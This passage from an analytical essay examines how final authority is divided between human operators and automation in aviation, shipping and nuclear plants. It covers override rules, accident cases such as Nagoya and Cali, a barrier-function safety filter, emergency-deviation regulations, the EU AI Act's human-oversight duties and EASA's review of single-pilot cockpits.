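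Designers can help the pilot without taking authority away. In *Decision support information for takeoff safety in the human-centered automation*, Inagaki, Takae and Moray (1999) tested a display that gave a "Go" or "Abort" message after an engine failure, while the pilot kept the final decision. It worked better than a conventional display. The message leaves the pilot less to work out in the last seconds, but pilots may come to follow it without checking.

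Existing aircraft also influence the decision by withholding information. Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, notes that an engine fire bell may stay silent after V1 until the aircraft has climbed to about 400 feet or about 25 seconds have passed. The crew can no longer stop safely, so the alarm is of little immediate use and might provoke a dangerous attempt to stop. Delaying it reduces *f*, the chance of cancelling a correct action in the override rule. It also means the designers have decided in advance that the crew will not need the information during those seconds.

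A similar choice arises between the two pilots. *Rejected Takeoff Authority* (Albright, 2019) describes a policy under which either pilot can call for the crew to abandon the take-off, and the crew must obey. Only a few airlines use this policy, but it is common in business aviation departments with highly experienced pilots. The policy makes the response faster, at the risk that the captain will disagree with the decision.

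### Must a person always have the final authority?

Many designers follow the principle of human-centred automation, which requires people to keep final authority over the machine. Inagaki thinks that keeping people in charge is not always safe, and proposes that authority pass between people and automation according to the situation. He cites mathematical results suggesting that safety may require at least level six on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, at which the computer acts unless a person vetoes the action within a limited time. For emergencies that leave no time for a veto, he added a level at which the computer announces its action and then carries it out.

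His clearest example is a system that prevents combat aircraft from flying into the ground. It first warns the pilot to pull up. If he responds aggressively enough, the computer leaves him in control. Otherwise, it takes over and flies the recovery. Requiring the pilot's approval would defeat the system's purpose, because he may be unconscious or looking elsewhere.

Inagaki also discusses a Boeing 757 that hit a mountain near Cali, Colombia, in 1995. When the ground warning sounded, the pilot pulled up and applied maximum thrust, but the speed brakes, panels that slow the aircraft, were still extended from the descent. Inagaki argues that an automatic mechanism to retract them could have prevented the crash. The case for it is strong because the pilot was plainly trying to climb, and the mechanism would have helped him do so without having to decide whether climbing was right.

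The defence of human authority begins with the limits of design. Tessier and Dehais (2012), in *Authority Management and Conflict Solving in Human-Machine Systems*, give three reasons why even autonomous systems need human supervision:

- Algorithms can do only what their designers built them for and cannot cope with unknown situations.
- Some decisions, such as certain military ones, must be made by a person.
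- The operator must be able to take over from the algorithms.

The last of these largely restates the principle, but the first is a serious argument. Inagaki accepts much of it, since he says operators are there to adapt a system to events its designers did not anticipate. He and the principle's defenders differ mainly over emergencies that designers did anticipate and that leave too little time for a person to act. His position is stronger in those cases, provided the automation has reliable data. The defenders have the better case when a failure falls outside the design assumptions, because a computer with guaranteed authority can then keep doing the wrong thing.

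A person can have final authority without flying by hand. In an emergency in Colorado in December 2025, a crew reportedly left an emergency autoland system in control instead of taking over. Such systems can land an aircraft without a pilot's help and are mainly meant for when the pilot is incapacitated. If the report is right, the crew exercised their authority by deciding not to intervene. One case cannot show how often crews would make that choice correctly, but it shows that the decision to keep an override is separate from the decision to use it.

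### Fixed and changing authority

A fixed rule gives the same party priority every time. It is easy to teach and predict, which matters most when two crews must coordinate within seconds, as under the TCAS priority rule. But it does not adapt when conditions change. Inagaki's take-off rule instead depends on the aircraft's state, as does the A330's switch to alternate law when its airspeed readings disagree. Such rules can match authority to ability, but they need accurate measurements, and everyone has to know when authority has shifted.

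They also need a rule about who may make the change. Under what Tessier and Dehais call adaptive autonomy, the machine makes it. The machine can react faster but may keep people from taking over when they think it is wrong. Under adjustable autonomy, the person makes the change but may react too slowly or make a mistake. Under mixed initiative, either can make it, and Tessier and Dehais consider this the most promising approach if designers tune it properly. But they point out that one such proposal does not say who should have priority when the two disagree, which is the hardest part of the problem.

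The automation may also need to predict what the person will do. *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS* (Hajnorouzi, Rakow and Fränzle, 2025) derives a simplified model of a driver from a computer simulation of human thinking. It then treats driving as a game in which the automation must avoid every unsafe state, whatever the modelled driver does. If the automation can do this, the software produces a strategy that is mathematically guaranteed to avoid those states. The guarantee covers only behaviour included in the model, so the researchers also test the strategy against the fuller simulation. That simulation still only approximates a person, and they have tried the method only in a simplified driving scenario.

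Shared authority, like the shared steering in the Delft experiment, can be worse than either party acting alone if the two have different goals. Inagaki describes an Airbus A300-600R that crashed at Nagoya in 1994 after the pilot accidentally selected the go-around mode, which makes the aircraft climb away from the runway. He kept trying to descend and land. The autopilot treated his inputs as a disturbance and countered them with the horizontal tail, and the aircraft eventually stalled.

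A conflict with the automation also affects the person's judgement. Tessier and Dehais cite flight-simulator experiments in which operators became so absorbed in resolving such a conflict that they missed critical alarms. A pilot in that state still formally has authority but is less likely to notice the information needed to exercise it.

According to Aerospace America's *Professor Amy Pritchett Calls for Team Autonomy to Safeguard Global Airspace*, Pritchett, a professor of aerospace engineering, criticises designs in which autonomy "grabs the controls" while people watch. She argues for teams of people and automation with shared responsibility and explainable behaviour. Better teamwork should make disagreements rarer, but designers would still have to decide what happens when people and automation disagree and time is running out.

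### A filter that limits the automation

Faulty automation may also corrupt the measurements that determine its own authority. Suppose software adjusts its help according to how hard the pilot is working. Faulty help changes the aircraft's path and the pilot's workload, and the software may treat the new workload as normal and let the faulty help continue.

Uzun and Yildiz (2026), in *Barrier Functions Against Safety Drift in Shared Control*, compare the real flight with a simulated one in which the pilot has no help. Their filter uses three barrier functions, each a number that is positive inside a permitted region and zero at its edge. Two keep the pilot's workload between an upper and a lower limit, and the third keeps the aircraft and pilot close to the unassisted simulation. They define workload as *y*² + *v*², where *y* is the pilot's control command and *v* is its rate of change.

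The filter works in four steps:

1. The computer calculates how the aircraft and pilot would behave without assistance.
2. It sets the workload limits from that calculation, so faulty assistance cannot move them.
3. It takes the command that the automation wants to add to the pilot's.
4. It replaces that command with the closest one that keeps all three barrier functions from falling below zero.

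The filter limits how quickly a barrier function *b* can fall, and the limit tightens as *b* gets smaller. The rate of change of *b* must be at least −*γb*, where *γ* is a positive constant, so *b* cannot fall any further once it reaches zero at the edge. Reducing the assistance to zero always satisfies the conditions, so the filter can always find a solution. The filter never changes the pilot's own command, whereas the A330's stall protection restricts what the pilot can do.

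Uzun and Yildiz tested the filter in a simulation of an F-16 fighter whose pilot had to follow a changing pitch angle. After ten seconds, they switched on assistance that was either working properly or faulty in one of four ways. The table compares the average tracking error (root mean square) with each kind of assistance to that of the pilot alone.

| Assistance | Change in error, no filter | Change in error, with filter |
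|---|---|---|
| Working properly | −30.2% | −12.9% |
| Steadily drifting command | +13.8% | +0.9% |
| Frozen command | +7.5% | −0.5% |
| Reversed command | +61.9% | +11.1% |
| Command 35 times too strong | +76.7% | −13.3% |

The filter removed most of the harm in all four fault cases. The excessively strong command even became useful, probably because it was in the right direction and the filter reduced its size. But the filter also removed more than half the benefit of assistance that worked properly, so it is worth using if faults are common or dangerous, but not if they are very rare and mild.

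The simulation used a linear equation in place of a human pilot, representing a well-trained one who keeps the aircraft stable without help. This assumption limits where the method applies, because the filter protects people by returning them to unassisted flight. The pilot of Air France 447 needed protection from his own commands, and this filter would not have changed them. The computer must also know what path the pilot is trying to follow. All four faults were in the assistance command, so the simulation did not cover a false sensor reading reaching the filter itself. The method limits workload and departure from the simulated flight, but that does not guarantee the aircraft will avoid a mountain.

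### What the calculations leave out

The override rule assumes that *q* is known, but it may not be for a new failure, and long experience of normal operation is a poor guide to a degraded system. Even in unchanged conditions, it takes a great deal of evidence to show that errors are rare. After about 50 interventions without a wrong one, a designer could be 95 per cent confident that *q* is below 6 per cent. Showing with the same confidence that it is below one in 1,600 would take nearly 5,000. The estimate of *h* may also be too high if it comes from simulator exercises with obvious faults.

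The rule also allows only two choices, to leave the automated action or to cancel it. People often do better by finding another. The driver of Iryo 6011 got the controller's order at Urda corrected instead of obeying it or simply refusing it. NATS's software could have set one flight plan aside instead of stopping or passing on bad data. A calculation leaves out any option that nobody has listed, so it may undervalue an operator who has time to think of one. This error is smaller in the last second before V1, when a pilot has little time to find another option.

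Calculating expected losses does not settle who should be held responsible for them. It would be unfair to blame an operator for an action he had no power to stop, or for failing to use an override when he had no sign that it was needed. Inagaki suggests that automation may take life-saving action without a direct command if the operator approved such actions beforehand. That works for dangers that were understood when he gave his approval. But a pilot who has accepted automatic recovery from a dive has not agreed to a recovery triggered by false data, and his approval should not make him responsible for the result.

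## Laws that permit departure from the rules or require human oversight

Designers can calculate in advance whether a person or a machine should have priority, but an operator in an emergency also needs to know what the law allows. Pilots, ships' crews and US reactor operators may depart from written rules when following them would be dangerous. The European Union's AI Act requires companies to build certain AI systems so that people can oversee, override and stop them. Both kinds of law are of little use to people who lack the time, information or controls to act.

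### Three emergency clauses

The clause that permits pilots to depart from the rules is in *Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command*, in title 14 of the US Code of Federal Regulations. For ships, the clause is Rule 2(b) of COLREG, the international regulations for preventing collisions at sea, which the Irish Statute Book reproduces. The clause for US reactors is in title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations.

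| | Pilots: 14 CFR 91.3 | Ships: COLREG Rule 2(b) | US reactors: 10 CFR 50.54(x) and (y) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may depart | The pilot in command | Nobody named; the rule covers anyone applying COLREG | The company that holds the licence |
| Condition | An in-flight emergency requires immediate action | Departure is necessary to avoid immediate danger | The public needs immediate protection, and no adequate action within the licence is immediately apparent |
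| Approval | None | None | At least a licensed senior operator, beforehand |
| Report | In writing, if the regulator asks | None in the rule | To the NRC within one hour |

The pilot's clause is the simplest to use. It lets a pilot depart from any of the general flight rules, but only as far as the emergency requires. According to the FAA's *Emergency Procedures* (2015), a pilot who departs from a controller's clearance must tell the controller as soon as possible, because other aircraft may be in the way, and must obtain a new clearance.

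The rule for ships, still in IMO's *COLREG* (2026), is closer to a duty. Sailors must take account of any special circumstances, including the limitations of the vessels, that may make a departure from the rules necessary. Rule 2(a) adds that owners, masters and crews remain answerable for neglecting a precaution those circumstances require. A master who obeyed every other rule and still hit another ship could therefore be at fault for not departing from them.

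A departure can be dangerous if the other ship does not expect it. Suppose two ships are approaching head-on, two nautical miles apart, each at 15 knots, and would meet in four minutes. The normal rule is that both turn right, but one has shallow water on its right. If it turns left while the other turns right, both move towards the same side. Slowing down and radioing the other ship would be safer, because the other ship's expected turn would still move their paths apart.

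### How the reactor clause came about

The reactor clause has the strictest conditions. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Immediate notification requirements for operating nuclear power reactors* gives the plant one hour to report a departure, unless it already did so when declaring an emergency. The requirement for approval suits plants whose designers try to give operators half an hour before safety depends on their actions, whereas a pilot might lose the aircraft while seeking approval for a manoeuvre.

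Until 1983, US regulations did not let reactor operators depart from their licences under any circumstances. NRC (1982), which proposed allowing such departures, gave an example from Three Mile Island. Operators there had to isolate the accumulators, tanks that use nitrogen pressure to force water into the reactor, to keep nitrogen out of the core. The technical specifications, the detailed operating limits in the licence, prohibited this while the reactor was still at substantial pressure. Nobody had foreseen the need during licensing. The NRC also pointed out that emergency procedures might conflict when several things failed at once, and that a routine test might fall due during an accident and distract the crew.

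The NRC decided not to require its own staff to agree to a departure, because that would have shifted the burden of safety from the company to the regulator, and NRC staff at the site might not have been qualified to judge. It would review each case afterwards but penalise a company only if the action was unreasonable in all the circumstances. This standard is fair because it does not require the operators to have been right. But the NRC acknowledged that its proposal gave little guidance on when a departure was allowable, and asked for comments on this.

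It is less clear that the right person makes the decision. Commissioner Victor Gilinsky wanted a senior operator to make it because he understood that ordinary operators were not trained or tested on the reasons for the technical specifications. But the NRC's *Clarified Requirements When Licensees Depart From a License Condition or Technical Specification* (2008), a draft issued for comment, states that the decision passes to more senior staff if they are available. These staff need not hold an operator's licence or obtain a senior operator's agreement. This gives rank priority over the knowledge that concerned Gilinsky. An industry template required the emergency director to obtain a senior operator's approval as well, which seems better when there is time. The NRC allows plants to do this but does not require it.

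A newer set of rules, Part 53, applies the same conditions to plants licensed under it. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Facility licensee requirements* lets a "generally licensed reactor operator" approve the departure at "self-reliant-mitigation" plants, instead of a senior operator. As the name suggests, these plants are meant to depend less on their operators in an accident. That may justify a different licence for ordinary operation, but it is a weaker reason in an emergency that the designers did not foresee, when the operator has to understand why a limit exists before deciding to break it.

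### Permission does not provide an override

An emergency clause permits operators to break a rule, but it does not change what the equipment lets them do. Before 1983, US reactor operators could physically take some actions that their licences prohibited, but the NRC found them reluctant to do so, and the new clause addressed that reluctance. Such a clause could not have helped the captain of Qantas 72, whose sidestick had no effect while the false command lasted, or the crew at Fukushima, who had no power to move the valves. Nor does permission to break the flight rules remove a software limit on how far a pilot can raise the nose. Only the designers can provide an override, so a regulator that wants one has to require it when approving the design.

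According to a note in the FAA's *Emergency Procedures* (2023), an emergency autoland or descent system may take over the aircraft if the pilot is incapacitated, and may depart from the rules to meet the emergency. The regulation itself still mentions only the pilot in command. The note is a practical solution, since such a system would be of little use if it needed the pilot's permission to leave the cleared route.

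Part 53 allows a plant to adjust its output to follow demand if an automatic protection system, an automated control system or a licensed operator can immediately refuse a demand that would threaten safe operation. Any one of the three is enough, so the decision to refuse can be left to a machine. This is easy to justify because a wrong refusal usually means only some lost electricity.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

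Article 14 applies to AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. The provider, usually the company that develops the system, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The provider can build in the necessary measures or specify measures for the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people overseeing it must be able to:

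- understand what it can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected behaviour;
- remain aware that people tend to rely too much on automated output;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or stop it with a button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe state.

The list covers information and means of control but does not mention time separately, so a regulator would have to treat time as part of making oversight effective. The required stop procedure also depends on having a safe state to stop in. A stop button may be enough for a factory machine but not for a car in traffic.

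Telling people about over-reliance may do little to prevent it. In an experiment by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, practice with failures made people check an automated aid more thoroughly, so a provider that takes the duty seriously should offer such practice as well as a warning in the manual.

The words "appropriate and proportionate" leave room for limits on an override. People sometimes cancel correct actions, so a provider could reasonably argue for a delay or a second person's confirmation in some systems. Giving the overseer no way to intervene would be harder to justify.

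### Which safety systems the Act covers

The Act does not cover many of the automated constraints in railways, aircraft and reactors because they are not AI under its definition. An AI system has to infer how to produce its output, so software that only carries out rules written by people does not qualify. The definition would normally exclude a conventional railway interlocking, TCAS, MCAS and a reactor trip with fixed limits.

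The high-risk class includes AI used as a safety component in managing road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or supplies of water, gas, heating and electricity. It also includes AI safety components in certain products, such as lifts and cableways, when EU law requires an independent body to assess the product. Trains, cars, aircraft and marine equipment have their own EU safety laws. Article 14 does not apply to them directly, but the European Commission must take the article's requirements into account when it makes new rules for AI safety components under those laws. Article 14 could therefore apply directly to an AI system that controls a city's traffic lights, but not to one that drives a car.

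These duties do not apply yet. An amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as infrastructure, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for products. Until the duties apply, nobody can know how strictly regulators will interpret "effective" oversight.

### Blame and the duty to oversee

Critics object that requiring human oversight can give companies someone to blame. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for an operator who absorbs the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash.

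Suppose a company assigns one employee to check an AI system's decisions. The system sends him 60 alerts an hour, and each takes two minutes to assess, so he can check only half of them properly. If one of the others leads to an accident, the company can point out that he had an override and did not use it.

Air traffic controllers may already face a similar problem. Cindy Hendrikse, an aviation-law researcher, writes on allAfrica that most of the controllers she surveyed in several countries said they used workarounds (temporary non-standard procedures or manual steps) to get past the limitations of automated systems. She reports that this led to incidents such as reduced separation between aircraft, and asks who would be liable for an accident. She also found no explicit international standard that requires national regulators to certify automated air traffic control systems. The article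 does not give the number of controllers surveyed, so it is better evidence that the problem exists than of how common it is.

An operator may also understand a situation but be unsure whether he is allowed to act. Chirgwin (2026), in *Human Authority in the Age of Intelligent Systems*, illustrates this with an invented control room for driverless mining trucks. Each operator supervises more than 20 vehicles, receives many false alarms and does not know when to step in or let the system resolve the problem itself. Operators also worry about how managers will judge their interventions. In an improved version of the control room, the screen explains why a truck has stopped and shows whether the operator may observe, intervene or call someone else, and managers promise not to blame anyone for a decision made in good faith.

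Both versions are hypothetical. Chirgwin uses them to illustrate an index of human authority that nobody has yet validated. But showing operators what they are authorised to do is sensible and fairly cheap, and an inspector could check for it.

Supporters of the Act can reply that it places duties on companies. The provider must make effective oversight possible, and the deployer must choose people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. Companies that fail in these duties risk fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. In the 60-alert example, the deployer has probably broken the Act by giving the employee more work than he can do, and the provider may have broken it too if the design made so many alerts unavoidable.

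This is a good answer within the Act itself, but it does not stop an employer from dismissing the overseer or a prosecutor from charging him under another law. Early public criticism may also focus on the person who gave the last order, as some of it did after Urda. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act gives more direct protection by making the person who could take the controls immune from prosecution for how the car drives itself. EU countries could similarly protect overseers who had too little time or information to intervene. For this to work, companies would have to measure how long a check takes and record how many each person had to do.

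### Can automation replace the second pilot?

Aircraft manufacturers have proposed using automation to reduce the number of people in the cockpit, the reverse of adding a person to oversee a machine. They told EASA, the European aviation regulator, that cockpits were already automated enough for one pilot to fly long periods of the cruise while the other slept. This arrangement, called extended minimum-crew operations, might later lead to single-pilot operations, in which one pilot is alone in the cockpit from take-off to landing.

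EASA commissioned research into whether either arrangement could be as safe as having two pilots fly together. According to FLYER, a consortium led by the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre carried it out. EASA explains that, for single-pilot operations, the researchers drew on their work on the cruise proposal, reviewed the literature and analysed existing commercial flights with one pilot. They also consulted interested groups. EASA's *Final Report on Stakeholder Engagement* carries a disclaimer that the report expresses the contractor's opinion.

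The researchers concluded in June 2025 that equivalent safety "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated" with current cockpits, according to AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single-Pilot Operations Research* (2025). AFM.aero's *European Regulator Rules Out Single-Pilot Airline Operations Amid Safety Concerns* (2025) lists the risks that current technology could not adequately reduce, including incapacitation, fatigue, drowsiness and the loss of cross-checking between pilots. The finding also applied to the more limited proposal to use two pilots for take-off and landing and one in the cruise.

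The researchers found that the evidence could not establish that reduced crews would be as safe, not that they would cause more accidents, so the headline about ruling out single-pilot flights overstates the finding. Safety would be hard to prove directly. If the acceptable rate were one fatal accident in five million flights, it would take about 15 million flights without a fatal accident to be 95 per cent confident that the true rate was no higher. Even so, the companies proposing the change should have to make the case for it, since passengers would bear much of the risk.

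EASA paused its work on new rules. AVweb's *EASA Pulls Back On Single-Pilot Ops* reports that the agency wants cockpits to have systems for managing workload, monitoring the pilot's health and detecting security threats before it reconsiders the cruise proposal. Pilots' unions welcomed the pause. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, had already argued that putting economic gains first tends to harm safety. Its members have jobs at stake, just as manufacturers have sales at stake, but the research supports its main safety concern. Airbus was expected to continue its own research, according to AFM.aero's *European Regulator Halts Single-Pilot Certification Efforts Amid Safety and Technology Concerns* (2025).

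Incapacitation is probably easier for automation to handle than the loss of cross-checking. Suppose a pilot has a one-in-a-million chance of becoming incapacitated in any hour, and a fault that needs human judgement occurs once in 10,000 hours. The pilot is alone for four hours, and the other pilot needs ten minutes to wake up and take over. If the events are independent, a fault will occur during those ten minutes on about one flight in 15 billion. But the lone pilot will face a fault while fit and awake on about one flight in 2,500. If he misjudges one fault in 100, and a second pilot would have caught half of those mistakes, losing the cross-check adds one uncorrected mistake in about 500,000 flights.

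These figures are invented, and smoke or a loss of cabin pressure could disable both the pilot and the equipment. The figures still suggest that monitoring a pilot's health would solve only a small part of the problem. The resting pilot may also return too late to help, as the captain of Air France 447 did.

Automation can check a pilot's actions against a known rule, for example by comparing the altitude he selects with the one the controller assigned. It is less useful when the crew must decide which instruments to believe, because the automation may depend on the same faulty instruments. A second person does not always help either. The Tupolev's crew over Überlingen ignored a colleague who was right about TCAS. A useful test would compare the decisions of two-pilot crews and single pilots with automation when both face the same unexpected failures in a simulator, including some in which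 the automation has false data.
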